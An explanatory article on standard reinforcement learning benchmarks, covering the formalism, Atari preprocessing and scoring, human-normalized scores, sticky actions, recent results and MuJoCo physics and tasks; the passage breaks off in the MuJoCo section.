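# Standard Benchmarks in Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Atari, MuJoCo, Particle World and StarCraft

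## What is a reinforcement learning benchmark?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in a world, usually a simulated one, receives numerical rewards, and learns to change its behaviour to increase the total reward. A reinforcement learning benchmark is a fixed set of such worlds together with a procedure for training, scoring and comparing learning algorithms on them. Over the past decade, researchers have judged most new algorithms on a handful of testbeds. The single-agent testbeds include the Atari 2600 games of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) and the simulated robots that run on the physics engine MuJoCo. The multi-agent testbeds include the small two-dimensional tasks of the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) and the battles of the StarCraft Multi-Agent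 Challenge (SMAC).

### One agent and one game

In Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, the agent receives an observation at each time step, in this case the picture on the screen. It then chooses an action: move the paddle up, move it down, or leave it still. Its reward is +1 if the opponent has just missed the ball, −1 if the agent has missed it, and 0 on the great majority of steps. The loop then repeats with the next picture.

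An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Today the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the picture and outputs a probability for each action. One game of Pong, from the first serve until a player has 21 points, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so a Pong agent's return lies between −21 and +21. In a training run, the algorithm adjusts the policy over many episodes. The result depends partly on luck, because the network starts from random weights and the agent tries random moves. Researchers therefore repeat the run with several seeds, the numbers that fix those random choices, and average the results.

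Most algorithms maximise a discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, but it also creates a small mismatch between training and evaluation. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that Atari papers report the undiscounted return, although most of the agents were optimising the discounted one.

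How an episode ends affects what the agent learns. An episode terminates when the world reaches an end state, such as a win or a crash, and is truncated when a time limit cuts it off. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used software library for running environments, separates the two and gives the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the agent can earn no reward after it and so has no reason to avoid crossing it on course for a wall. If the finish line only truncates the episode, the algorithm counts the rewards the agent could still have earned, and the agent learns to give up a little speed to drive more safely.

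Theorists model this as a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple (S, A, P, R, ρ₀, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward, ρ₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and γ is the discount factor. Some writers leave γ out of the tuple because it describes the agent's goal more than how the world works. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Solving the MDP means finding a policy π with the largest expected discounted return.

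Three families of reinforcement learning algorithm appear often in benchmark results. Q-learning estimates the return from each action in each state and picks the action with the highest estimate; Deep Q-Networks (DQN) use a neural network to make the estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that did better than expected. The most popular of these methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), keeps each adjustment small. Model-based methods use a model of the next state and reward, often a learned one, to plan ahead or to generate extra training data.

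A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the game does not quite fit the definition of an MDP if the screen is taken as the state. The frame is an observation, and part of the state, the ball's velocity, is hidden. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) allows for this by adding a set of possible observations, Ω, and a function O that gives the probability of each observation. The best action may depend on earlier observations as well as the latest one, so the agent needs some kind of memory. Atari agents commonly get a crude memory, the last few frames stacked together, and Castro argues that researchers should treat the whole ALE as a POMDP for this reason.

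### Several agents with partial views

Now suppose that a team of agents shares one reward, and that each member sees only its own part of the situation. The standard model is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. In the form that Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, gives (with the letters changed to match those above), it is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, P, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

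- I is the set of agents, and S the set of states, with a distribution over starting states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes up a joint action.
- P gives the probability of the next state after a joint action, and R the single reward that the whole team receives for it.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and O gives the probability of each combination of observations.
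- H is the horizon, meaning the number of steps before the episode stops, and γ is the discount factor as before.

A solution is one policy per agent, and each policy maps that agent's own history to an action without access to teammates' observations.

This last condition makes the problem very hard in the worst case. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from 2000, that finding the best joint policy for two or more agents over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. An algorithm can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, and known exact methods for a POMDP take exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can exist for the Dec-POMDP, and any exact method most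 likely needs doubly exponential time.

Amato offers a counting argument for intuition. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, an agent can have 2⁵ = 32 different observation histories. It therefore has 2³² policies, about 4.3 billion, and a pair of such agents has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ joint policies. One more step squares that number. Counting doesn't fully explain the difficulty, though, because a single controller who saw both agents' observations would have even more policies to choose from. The controller's problem is still easier because it can work out how likely each state is, given everything seen so far, and plan from there. A decentralised agent has to pick an action that goes well with whatever its partner may have seen, while its partner has to do the same, so the choices for all the different histories depend on one another.

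The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses the puzzle of deciding whether tiles can cover a large square board so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the matching Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two positions on the board at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile, which is its only real decision in the episode. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same; if they are adjacent, the tiles must be compatible; and the corner must have a prescribed tile. Breaking any of these rules gives a reward of −1. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies encode the same complete and valid tiling of the board, and the board can be exponentially larger than its description. With three or more agents, the problem remains hard even if their pooled observations would reveal the full state, so splitting control among the agents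 is enough to make it hard.

The theorem concerns the worst case over all Dec-POMDPs. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that this worst-case hardness need not carry over to the specific benchmarks researchers use.

Most cooperative methods ease the problem by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which happens in a simulator, the algorithm may use information about the whole team, including the true state and the other agents' observations and policies. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato traces the idea to older work on team decisions and planning, and remarks that nobody seems to have defined it formally. He describes two main ways of doing it. One is to learn a separate value estimate for each agent and combine these into an estimate for the team, which the algorithm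 can check against the shared reward. The other is to train a central "critic", a network that predicts the team's return, and use its predictions to judge which of each policy's actions helped. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the critic can use all the information because it isn't needed after training, and gives MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, as an example. Both approaches require a separate training phase with access to the extra information, which agents don't have if each must learn alone while doing its task.

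### Simulator, environment, task and benchmark

Researchers use these four words loosely, and Liu and David (2026), in *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks*, complain in particular about the first two. *Unity* (2018), a paper on using a game engine for AI research, defines the environment as the space in which the agent acts and the simulator as the platform that computes it. MuJoCo is a simulator. Given the forces at a robot's joints, it computes how the limbs move and what happens when a foot hits the floor. It has no goal, so nothing in it makes walking better than falling over.

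An environment wraps a simulator in the loop of observation, action and reward. The library that Towers and colleagues describe implements this loop with two functions. The first, "reset", starts an episode and returns an observation. The second, "step", takes an action and returns the next observation and the reward.

A task is what the agent has to achieve in an environment. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by splitting the MDP in two. The environment, in this narrow sense, consists of the states, actions and transitions, ⟨S, A, P⟩, while the task consists of the reward, starting states, discount factor and horizon, ⟨R, ρ₀, γ, H⟩. One maze can then hold many tasks, such as finding the exit, patrolling the corridors or avoiding traps. Common usage is looser and counts the reward as part of the environment, which is why "environment" and "task"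 are so often used interchangeably.

A benchmark adds a procedure that specifies which tasks to use, how much to train, how many seeds to run and which number to report. The names of the four testbeds do little to clarify this distinction. The Arcade Learning Environment is an interface that passes the agent's actions to an emulator of the old Atari console and returns screens and points for dozens of games. "MuJoCo results" are results on tasks that other people built on top of MuJoCo; the library by Towers and colleagues alone includes eleven. The Multi-Agent Particle Environment is a set of tasks rather than a single environment. SMAC is also a set of tasks, with 14 battle scenarios according to *SMACv2* (2022), the paper on its successor, and it uses the commercial game StarCraft II as its simulator.

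Software specifies the procedure less fully than the other parts of a benchmark. Liu and David examined 18 reinforcement learning frameworks and found that only one had a dedicated component for comparing algorithms under the same settings. Presumably, then, much of what makes a set of tasks a benchmark is set out in papers and researchers' own scripts, and can differ from one paper to the next.

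### What a benchmark can report

The most familiar metric is final performance, the average return at the end of a training run of an agreed length. Sample efficiency is how well an algorithm performs for a given amount of interaction with the environment. On Atari, final performance is usually measured after 200 million frames, which is about 38 days of play at 60 frames per second, while sample efficiency is measured with the "100k" protocol, which stops after 400,000 frames, or just under two hours. Both metrics are points on the same kind of learning curve, and Castro cites evidence that the ranking of algorithms can depend heavily on where training stops. Neither metric accounts for computation, so an algorithm can need few frames but use far more processor time on each of them.

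The natural measure for battles is the win rate, the share of test episodes that the team wins. It ignores the margin of victory, so a win with one survivor counts as much as a rout. But it is easy to interpret and does not depend on how the designers assigned partial rewards during training.

These numbers usually come from the environment in which the agent trained. Researchers test an image classifier on pictures it wasn't trained on, but they train a reinforcement learning agent on Pong and then measure how well it plays Pong. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the Atari and MuJoCo benchmarks as examples of this practice. The practice is reasonable because the benchmark tests the learning algorithm, and researchers want to know how good a policy it can find without being given the environment's rules. Some generalisation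 also occurs within a single game, since the agent will encounter ball positions it hasn't seen before. But the score doesn't measure how well the agent would play if the paddle were shorter.

A second, less obvious overlap is between the games used to choose settings such as the learning rate and the games used to report scores. Ideally, these would be separate groups, but Castro writes that separating them has become less common, so researchers now often use the same games for both.

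Measuring the remaining quantity, performance on unseen variants, requires a different kind of benchmark. The standard protocol in Procgen, a suite of games with procedurally generated levels, is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. Variants can differ in the task or the environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a heating controller. A new target temperature in the same building changes the reward, while the same target in a different building changes the transitions. Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the difference between performance in training and on the new variants. Kirk and colleagues warn that the gap should be reported alongside the scores themselves, because an agent that does no better than chance in both settings has a gap of zero.

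## What does an Atari score measure?

An agent's score in an Atari game is the number of points it collects in an episode, usually averaged over many episodes. The score depends on how well the agent plays and on settings in the software that connects it to the game. To average results across dozens of games, researchers also rescale each score against a human player's, so whether an agent's play counts as "superhuman" often depends on who that player was.

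### One decision, step by step

The game runs in Stella, a program that emulates the Atari 2600 console. After each action, the ALE reads the new picture, the change in score and whether the game is over. Each frame is an image of 210 by 160 pixels and lasts a sixtieth of a second. The console's memory holds only 1,024 bits. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) treats these bits as the real state of the game because, together with the joystick input, they determine what happens next, although agents normally get only the picture.

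The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre, and a fire button, which makes 18 possible actions. In many games, several of these do the same thing. Castro gives the example of Phoenix, a shooting game with only 8 distinct actions. By default, most libraries give the agent only the distinct actions for each game. Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle controller, a dial that turns continuously, which the ALE replaces with discrete moves to the left and right.

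With the usual frame skip of 4, the software repeats each of the agent's actions for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second. This simplifies the learning problem and speeds up training. The agent receives only the last two of those four frames, merged into one picture by taking the higher value at each pixel. This merging, or "pooling", keeps flickering objects visible. Because of the console's limits, some games drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow glow of 1970s televisions to hide the flicker. Without pooling, a missile could be missing from the one frame that the agent sees.

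The software then shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 pixels, converts it to greyscale and stacks it with the previous three. The four pictures cover about a quarter of a second of play. This preprocessing has hardly changed since the early agents. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from a continuous stream of data, still uses this picture size and a stack of four.

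Games award points on very different scales. DQN clips every reward to between −1 and 1 so that it can train on all of them with the same settings, and many later researchers have done the same. The reported score still counts the real points, so an agent can learn to maximize something other than its score. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes an agent that learned to avoid strikes in Bowling. The game gives the 300 points for a perfect run of strikes as a single reward, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking down the pins one by one brings many small rewards.

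Two further settings determine where episodes begin and end. At the start, the software makes the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, typically up to 30, so that it doesn't always begin in the same situation. Many games give the player several lives, and some researchers end a training episode when the agent loses one, although they test it on whole games. Ending episodes early gives the agent a clear signal that losing a life is bad. Machado and colleagues advise against this because it relies on knowledge about particular games, and they cite evidence that it can lower an agent's score.

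Castro trained DQN under different versions of these settings, with five seeds for each. Changing the frame skip, the number of stacked frames, the action set or the life-loss rule could change the scores a lot. Among common libraries, Dopamine and Gymnasium leave the life-loss rule off by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 turn it on. Two researchers who keep their library's default could therefore both run DQN on Breakout and train on different tasks without noticing.

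The time limit also affects scores. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit, and researchers have used both. Toromanoff and colleagues add that several leading agents have almost the same score in Atlantis because they all survive until time runs out. They would drop the limit and stop an episode only after five minutes without any reward. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, prefers to keep the 30-minute limit, partly because an agent can run in circles forever in games like Kangaroo and partly because a limit rewards agents that score quickly.

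### Memorised play and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and neither does the emulated version. Each game always starts in the same state, and the same actions lead to the same outcome. An open-loop policy, which follows a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it observes, can therefore earn a high score.

Machado and colleagues demonstrate this with an algorithm they call the Brute, which stores every sequence of actions and observations it has tried in a tree. Because nothing in the game is random, one try is enough to determine exactly how many points a sequence earns. The Brute replays the best sequence found so far and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. In an earlier evaluation under a different protocol, the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

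Random waiting at the start does little against this. Once the waiting is over, the game is as predictable as before, and in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the waiting has no effect at all. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones is another option. But in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, a single jump over the edge loses a life, so this method also lowers the scores of agents that play well.

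Machado and colleagues propose "sticky actions" instead. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action it executed instead of taking the agent's latest choice. A new action takes effect a third of a frame late on average, so an agent that watches the screen can easily adjust. A memorised sequence soon loses its timing. If it contains 20 changes of action, the chance that they all happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

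The table shows average scores from their test on five games, after 50 million frames of training with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
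| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders in the deterministic version, but with sticky actions it lost more than 60% of its score on every game. DQN's scores changed by at most 11%. A third method, a simpler learner with hand-designed features, lost up to about a fifth of its score, so sticky actions can also lower the scores of agents that respond to the screen.

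Sticky actions are now common but not universal, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a 2017 agent that adds six improvements to DQN, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life-loss signal. Its median score, on a scale where 100% is the human world record, fell from the published 4.20% to 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the difference between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. Part of the drop may have other causes, since they used their own implementation and had enough compute for only one seed in most games. Still, comparing a new agent trained under these stricter rules with Rainbow's published scores could hide a real improvement of that size.

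### The human-normalized score

A Pong score can't exceed 21, while scores in Chopper Command run to nearly a million. A plain average over games would mostly measure Chopper Command. The usual remedy is the human-normalized score:

human-normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gives 0 and the reference human gives 1. Many papers multiply by 100 and report percentages. Here is the calculation for an imaginary agent on three games, using the reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

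| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 3,630 | 0.50 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 100 | 0.001 |

In Breakout, for instance, the agent's normalized score is (400 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 398.3 / 28.8 = 13.8. The mean over the three games is 4.8 and the median is 0.5. The Breakout score raises the mean to almost five times the human level, even though the agent is only halfway to the reference human in one game and barely above random play in another.

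The mean is so high because the reference human was only about 29 points better than random play in Breakout. Another 100 points would raise the mean by 1.2 in Breakout but by only 0.0005 in Private Eye. The median, by contrast, can miss large improvements in a single game. The agent could improve from 0.001 to 0.49 in Private Eye without changing the median. Fan recommends reporting both the mean and the median. Many recent papers instead use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. Another option is to cap each game's score at 1 before averaging, which gives our agent a mean of 0.5. Capping draws attention to the games an agent plays badly, but it hides any progress beyond the human reference.

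### From the first baselines to Agent57

Bellemare and colleagues published the first ALE results with the platform in 2013, using simple learners that estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as which colours appear where on the screen. DQN replaced these features with a neural network that learned its own from the pixels. Two additions kept training stable. DQN stored past experience in a memory and learned from random samples of it, and it computed its learning targets with a second copy of the network that changed less often. *From Pixels to Actions*, a Google Research blog post by DQN's creators, reports that performance deteriorated severely without the memory.

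An early version of DQN averaged 168 points in Breakout, against 31 for an expert human player, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026). The famous version followed in 2015. It played 49 games with the same algorithm, network design and settings, and reached a level comparable to that of a professional games tester. It also established the standard budget of 200 million frames. (Castro gives its length as 38 hours, a slip for 38 days.)

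Rainbow reached a human-normalized median of about 2 and a mean of about 8 with the same budget. The next agent, MuZero, learns a model of the game and uses it to search possible futures before each move. It scored 864 in Breakout, and it had the highest median of all the agents in Fan's comparison.

All of these methods did poorly on a few games. In Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, an agent that moves at random almost never scores, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Agent57, published in 2020, added a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trained a family of policies, from ones that explored heavily to ones that only tried to score, and learned which to use at each stage of training. It was the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games in the usual set.

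Agent57 used 100 billion frames of experience, 500 times the standard amount, which Fan converts into 52.7 years of continuous play. It also had a lower median and mean score than MuZero, because its designers aimed to get every game above the human reference rather than to raise the highest scores further. Which of the two was the better Atari player depends on the choice of summary statistic.

### Two hours of play

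While some researchers increased the amount of training experience, Kaiser and colleagues reduced it. Their Atari 100k benchmark, introduced with the agent SimPLe, allows 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play. Its 26 games were chosen to need little advanced exploration or memory, although one of them, Private Eye, is hard to explore.

SimPLe learned to predict the game's next frames and trained on its own predictions. Its mean human-normalized score was 0.33. SimPLe beat Rainbow in the published comparison, but Castro recalls that a later study tuned Rainbow for the small budget and found it significantly stronger. Later agents with better learned models exceeded the human reference on average. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists means of 1.12 for DreamerV3 and 1.46 for DIAMOND. The same paper names EfficientZero V2 as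 the best agent of the time. EfficientZero V2 succeeds EfficientZero, a data-efficient relative of MuZero, and also searches ahead before each action.

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") showed in 2023 that an agent could do very well without learning to simulate the game. It uses a much larger network than DQN and learns far more from each piece of experience. At its best setting, it updates its network eight times per decision, 32 times as often as DQN, which updates once every four decisions. An ordinary agent updated this often would overfit to its small stock of experience. BBF counters this by periodically resetting part of the network, among other measures. It also learns by predicting how its internal representation of the game will change.

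An agent can be called "superhuman on Atari 100k" and still score below the human reference in most games. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives BBF a mean human-normalized score of 2.25, more than twice the human reference, with a median of 0.92 and an interquartile mean of 1.05. BBF beat the human reference on 12 of the 26 games.

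A high score is also limited evidence that an agent understands the game. Lu and colleagues took five agents that learn a model of the game, trained them on Pong, and froze the models. They then trained new policies from scratch entirely inside the frozen models and tested them in the real game. The original policy of one agent, DIAMOND, had won by 19.7 points on average, while its new policy lost by 9.6. For another agent, STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible. In the frozen models, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason.

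In the same comparison across all 26 games, with four of the agents, the original policies did better in at least 22 games for each agent. Each agent was trained with only one seed, but the drops are so large and consistent that luck is unlikely to explain them. One possible explanation is that the model only needs to be accurate near what the agent is currently doing, since new experience from the real game keeps correcting it. An Atari 100k score measures the policy this process produces and is only weak evidence of whether the model would work on its own.

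### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

Recent work on the 100k budget has been as much about computation as about record scores. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, asked whether BBF would improve with five times as many parameters. Widening the network lowered the interquartile mean from 0.84 to 0.72. Training five networks of the original size and averaging their estimates raised it to 0.96, but took about eight times as much computation as BBF. To save computation, they ran every agent with two updates per decision instead of eight, which is why BBF's score here is lower than its published one. The five-network agent's 0.96 is also below the 1.05 that BBF reaches with eight updates, so the result supports averaging but does not set a record.

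NASDAQ, an agent by Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), trains much faster than DreamerV3 but scores lower on Atari 100k, with a mean of 0.93 compared with the 1.25 they report for DreamerV3. DreamerV3's mean was 1.12 in the 2025 comparison above, so even a well-known agent's score differs noticeably from one paper to another.

Scores become very large with longer training. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports a mean of 31.3 and a median of 4.1 over 56 games for an agent whose policy is a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. DQN has a mean of 9.5 and a median of 1.8 in the same comparison. The new agent's mean is more than seven times its median, so a minority of games with very high scores must account for most of the mean.

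Some of the progress comes from giving agents a longer memory. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, added a memory of the last 160 observations to an agent that otherwise used the usual short stack of frames, which covers a quarter of a second. To save computation, they passed the older frames through a fixed network and stored the results instead of reprocessing the frames at every update. The interquartile mean rose by 36% at 200 million frames. Many games didn't benefit, but the overall gain suggests that the short stack leaves out information that matters in some games.

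The hardest games are still hard at the standard budget. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (October 2026), Lintunen and Machado tested their agent Wayfarer on ten games where progress has been slow, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. An "option" is a skill the agent can select as a single decision, such as walking right and climbing down a ladder. It consists of a policy and a rule for when to stop following it.

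Wayfarer discovers its options without using the score. One network learns features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays, which often correspond to moving between places that are hard to reach from one another. A second network learns two options for each feature, one that increases it and one that decreases it. A third network uses the score to learn which options and ordinary actions to choose. In Private Eye, after 6% of the training, a single option could take the player to a gun they need, which requires about 600 correct decisions in a row with ordinary actions.

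After 200 million frames with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life-loss signal, Wayfarer had a median of 0.69 and a mean of 0.54 over the ten games. It did better than Rainbow and another established agent of the same family, and about as well as DreamerV3, which collects its experience from several copies of the game at once. In a test with 100 million frames, the full agent's median was 2.5 times that of a version without options, but its mean was only 1.2 times as high. No agent scored above zero in Pitfall!, and in five of the ten games none beat the human reference. Agent57 had beaten that reference in every game six years earlier, but with 500 times as much experience.

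### Superhuman compared with whom?

According to Google Research, the reference human for all of these scores, who sets the 100% level, was a professional games tester. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the score compares an agent with a human who has played for two hours. Toromanoff and colleagues call this a beginner's baseline. MuZero's Breakout score supports their view, since its 864 points come to about 30 on the human-normalized scale, where 1 is the reference human's level.

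"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" proposed the human world record as a better reference and found records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the human tester scores 1, the record holders have a median of 44 and a mean of 993, compared with 2 and 8 for Rainbow. On a new scale, with random play at 0% and the record at 100%, Rainbow had a median of 2.8% even without a time limit and beat the record in 3 games. The paper's own improved version of Rainbow beat 4 records and had a median of 3.1%, which means that in half of the games it covered at most about 3% of the distance from random play to the record.

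Later agents have closed much of this gap, but not all of it. Fan extended the comparison to 57 games and gave Agent57 a mean of 126% of the world record, but at least 35 of the 57 records were still unbroken by any of the leading agents he examined. A few games with scores far above the record pull up the mean, as Breakout did in the three-game example. (Fan argues for judging agents by the number of records they break within 200 million frames. GDI, an agent he helped to develop, wins on this measure.) *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports the same pattern for LBC, the agent with the highest mean in its comparison. LBC's mean is about 112 times the level of the human tester, but only 77% of the world record once a cap limits the influence of the most extreme games.

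World records may be too demanding a standard for the word "superhuman". A record is the best result of many attempts by many people, while an agent's score is an average over ordinary episodes. Players also set records over several hours, which an agent limited to 30 minutes can't match in games where points accumulate steadily. People start a game with knowledge that agents lack. In River Raid, the player can shoot fuel tanks for points or fly over them to refuel. A person understands at once what fuel is for, but the agents that Toromanoff and colleagues trained shot the tanks for points and soon ran out of fuel.

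The best agents seem to play most Atari games better than a competent person with a couple of hours of practice, but many games worse than the best players in the world. This does not show that they learn better than people. BBF had about as much practice as the tester and still scored lower in most of the games it played. Agent57 had the equivalent of 52.7 years of continuous play, and Fan points out that nobody could have set a record after that much practice, because Atari games had not yet existed for that long.

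## What do the MuJoCo control tasks measure?

The MuJoCo tasks test whether an algorithm can learn coordinated movement. The agent sets the torque of every motor in a simulated body many times a second, whereas an Atari agent picks one of at most 18 joystick actions. In the best-known MuJoCo tasks, the return depends mainly on how fast the body moves and how long it stays upright. Some of the tasks are easier than a video of a running humanoid suggests. Policies with no hidden layers have done well on them, and in some cases most of the return is a bonus for not falling over.

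### What the engine computes

Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) presented MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", as a physics engine for model-based control, in which a controller simulates many possible movements before it chooses one.

MuJoCo describes a body by its joints. Hopper, a one-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, has four rigid parts connected by three joints. Six numbers describe its pose: the torso's horizontal position, height and tilt, and the three joint angles. Describing each part separately would take 12 numbers, three per part (two for position and one for angle), plus constraints to hold the leg together. Joint coordinates don't need those constraints because every setting of the six numbers represents a connected leg.

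The official documentation, MuJoCo's *Computation*, gives the equation of motion as

M v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here v̇ is the acceleration of the joints, and M is the inertia matrix, which depends on the body's current posture. The term c covers gravity and the Coriolis and centrifugal effects, and τ is the force from motors, springs and damping. The contact forces are f, and Jᵀ converts them into forces on the joints. The engine takes four steps:

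1. It works out from the joint angles where each part of the body is and which parts are touching something.
2. It computes M, c and τ.
3. It solves for the contact forces f.
4. It computes v̇ = M⁻¹(τ + Jᵀf − c) and moves the velocities and positions forward by a short timestep, which is 2 milliseconds in Hopper.

Finding f is the hard part. A rigid floor can push on a foot but can't pull it, and it stops pushing once the foot is moving away. So the upward force and the foot's upward velocity can't both be positive, which engineers call a complementarity condition. Once friction is included, solving for forces that satisfy the condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

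MuJoCo drops the strict condition. In the version that Todorov, in *Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints*, described in 2014, the engine looks for the contact impulses (forces multiplied by time) that minimise

½ fᵀ(A + R)f + fᵀ(v⁻ − v*)

subject to the rules that the floor can only push and that friction can't exceed a certain share of the push. The velocity at the contact point would be v⁻ without any contact impulse, and v* is the velocity the engine aims for. A measures how much an impulse changes that velocity, and R is a small positive term that makes the contact soft. The function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and has a single lowest point that a simple iterative method can find.

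Suppose a 1 kg ball hits the floor at 1 m/s, with no friction and a target velocity of zero. Then A = 1, v⁻ = −1, and the minimum is at f = 1/(1 + R). With R = 0, the impulse is 1 and the ball stops. With R = 0.1, the impulse is about 0.91, so the ball still moves down at 0.09 m/s and sinks slightly into the floor before later steps stop it.

Because the contacts are soft, feet sink slightly into the floor, and a foot can only start to slip sideways if it also moves slightly away from the surface. According to the documentation, real materials deform too, especially the soft feet of many robots, and the hard and soft models are two different approximations to reality. Todorov notes that the only way to validate any such model is to measure the contacts of real robots, which researchers rarely do.

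The benefit was speed. Todorov's engine took 0.1 milliseconds to compute one step for a humanoid with 27 degrees of freedom and 10 contacts. It stayed stable with timesteps of 10 milliseconds, so it ran 100 times faster than real time on one processor core. A million decisions in Hopper require four million physics steps, which would take less than seven minutes to compute even if each took as long as a humanoid step. Learning by trial and error needs experience on this scale. According to the documentation, no simulation is ever fast enough for optimisation, because extra speed allows more training data or longer plans. The soft contacts also give smoother derivatives to planners that need them, but most of the algorithms in benchmark tables treat the engine as a black box and benefit mainly from its speed.

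### Five bodies that learn to run

The engine became a benchmark through Gym, a library of environments that included MuJoCo tasks from 2016. Of the eleven in its successor, Gymnasium, papers most often report the five in the table. The details are those of the current version, v5, as given in the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* documentation. (The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium.)

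| Task | Observations | Actions | Bonus per step | The episode ends early if | Full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 1 | torso below 0.7 m or tilted more than 0.2 radians (11°) | 8 s |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | none | never | 50 s |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 1 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m or tilted more than 1 radian (57°) | 8 s |
| Ant | 105 | 8 | 1 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m | 50 s |
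| Humanoid | 348 | 17 | 5 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m | 15 s |

Every episode ends after at most 1,000 steps. The last column converts this limit into simulated time, which differs between tasks because the software repeats each action for four or five physics steps, and the length of a physics step also depends on the task.

The observations are exact measurements of the body, so the agent doesn't have to learn to interpret images. In the three flat tasks, they are the positions and velocities of the joints and torso. In Ant, 78 of the 105 numbers describe external forces on the body parts, and in Humanoid only 45 of the 348 are positions and velocities. The observations omit the horizontal position, which encourages a policy that runs the same way wherever the body is. The simulation is random only at the start of an episode, when the software adds a little noise to the standing pose. In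 Hopper the noise is at most 0.005 for each position and velocity.

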